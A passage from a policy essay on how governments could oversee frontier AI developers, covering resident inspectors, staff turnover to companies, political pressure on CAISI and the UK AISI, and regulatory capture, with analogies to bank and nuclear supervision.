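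Culture was also a problem. After the 2008 crisis, the Federal Reserve Bank of New York asked David Beim, a finance professor at Columbia University, to examine how it supervised banks. Staff told him that they and their colleagues deferred too much to banks and were reluctant to speak up. One reported seeing capture set in within three weeks. Rotating examiners every few years would be far too slow to prevent that, so an agency also needs managers who support examiners when banks complain about them.

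Federal law bars an examiner who has led the supervision of a bank from working for it for a year. But bank examination reports, unlike most nuclear inspection reports, are confidential. This protects banks from customer panic, though it also means outsiders usually learn of a weak examination only after the bank is in trouble.

### Resident inspectors for AI

A government could adapt these arrangements to frontier developers. Suppose a law let CAISI place four inspectors at each of five companies. At $250,000 each, the 20 inspectors would cost $5 million a year, half of CAISI's current budget. They could attend safety meetings and read incident records as they were filed. They would also learn about models used only inside the company, which testers in London or Brussels may never hear about. METR's evaluators already do some of this at Anthropic, but under an agreement that Anthropic can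 end.

Seven years would be far too long for an inspector to stay at an AI company, where models and staff change quickly. With a two-year limit, ten of the 20 inspectors would move each year, and each would arrive at a new company knowing about a rival's unreleased models and plans. Developers would object, with good reason, so the law would need strict penalties for leaks. Inspectors could also spend a few months at headquarters before each new posting, while their knowledge of the last company became less valuable.

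The agency could also separate the people who gather facts from those who decide what to do about them. Inspectors at the company would report what they saw, and colleagues who rarely met its staff would judge whether it was serious. The agency would then have to publish as much as it safely could, because headquarters can be too lenient even when inspectors do their jobs, as Davis-Besse shows.

### Losing staff to the companies

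The most common objection to building an in-house team is that the companies will hire its best people. If a fifth of AISI's technical staff left each year, about half of today's team would remain after three years. The EU AI Office can also lose people who want to stay, because the Commission generally can't employ temporary contract staff for more than six years.

A government is unlikely to match AI companies' pay, but it can offer other things researchers value, such as early access to several companies' models, a chance to publish, and influence over national policy. These may be enough to attract people for two or three years. An agency can prepare for such short stays by recruiting continuously, writing down its methods, and having at least two people learn to run each important test.

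A government keeps the software and test networks its staff build, even after those staff leave. AISI gives away Inspect, its software for running evaluations, so outside researchers can improve it and new recruits may already know how to use it. But tests go out of date. One test, Zero Energy, took five months to build, and models solved it the first time AISI used it. A government that paid for a large set of tests and then let its team shrink would soon have little of value left.

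Departures also have some benefits. Irving left AISI to start a nonprofit, which may give the government another source of independent advice. A tester who joins a developer may improve its safety work, and her former colleagues will have a contact there. Departures do much more harm when several senior people leave together, because their replacements have nobody to learn from.

### Political control

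Civil servants who own no shares in AI companies can still have a reason to soften their advice, because they work for politicians. Two unnamed former officials told the Associated Press (AP) that CAISI had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. The White House did not answer the AP's specific questions, so it is unclear how the arrangement works or whether it has changed any findings.

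Critics fear that officials could alter or suppress results that the technology industry would dislike. Amos Toh of the Brennan Center for Justice, a legal research group, also worries that treating AI safety mainly as a national security matter will keep decisions secret and push aside concerns such as privacy and civil rights. Others told a news agency that being closer to the president could bring CAISI more attention and perhaps more money.

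Closeness to a leader can help. AISI's letter had such an effect partly because its experts could reach the prime minister. But Burnham wanted to warn the public, while Trump has repeatedly called warnings about AI a "hoax", according to Hindustan Times' *After White House accord, Trump announces formation of Super Intelligence Force*. A CAISSI scientist with alarming results would need more courage to report them to superiors than AISI's experts did.

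Publication is a useful check because it lets outsiders see whether advice changed before it reached senior officials. In September 2025 CAISI, as it was then called, published a critical evaluation of models from the Chinese company DeepSeek. The evaluation was useful, but an unfavourable report on an American company's new model would be a much better test of the centre's independence, because criticism of a Chinese rival was unlikely to upset the White House. By August 2026 members of Congress were asking why the centre's reports had stopped.

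AISI has more freedom in practice but little legal protection. When ministers changed its name in February 2025, they also said it would not focus on bias or freedom of speech. UKTN reports that the government has since scrapped AISI's parent department, DSIT, though AISI's website still names it. AISI published its November letter because the prime minister asked it to, according to 10 Downing Street's *We need to draw a line in the sand*. We can't tell whether AISI could have published a letter that embarrassed him.

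A law could give the head of such an agency a fixed term and require the agency to publish a summary of each evaluation within, say, 60 days. If officials removed something for security reasons, the agency could be required to disclose that and show the full version to a legislative committee. These protections could still fail. NRC commissioners serve fixed five-year terms, but President Trump dismissed one of them, Christopher Hanson, in June 2025. Dismissing someone before a fixed term ends is at least visible, whereas people outside the government may not notice when a temporary director is privately told what to do.

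### When the agency itself is captured

An agency can favor the industry even if none of its staff owns shares or wants a company job. Until 1975, the US Atomic Energy Commission both promoted nuclear power and regulated its safety. Critics had long complained that the two jobs conflicted, so Congress split up the agency and gave the regulation to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission.

AI agencies face a similar conflict. CAISSI's full name begins "Center for Advancing Innovation", and the Commission enforces the AI Act while trying to build up European AI companies. In Britain, Leung led AISI's technical work and also helped establish AI Growth Zones, areas meant to attract data centres. There is no sign that this affected any test, but an official with both jobs might find it awkward to publish a harsh report about a company considering a large investment in Britain.

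Testers who help companies can also find it harder to criticise them. AISI shares its findings with developers so they can strengthen their safeguards, and it has a research agreement with Google DeepMind. This probably makes the models safer, but it can leave testers judging safeguards they helped to improve. AISI could ask people who had no part in designing a safeguard to test the finished version.

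Outsiders could look for signs of capture in the agency's record. They could count how often it has published findings that a company disputed and check how long publication took. They could also compare its reports with later incidents to see whether it had missed or played down a danger. If an agency had tested 30 models and never published anything a developer disliked, that might be chance, but a legislature would have good reason to ask for its unpublished drafts.
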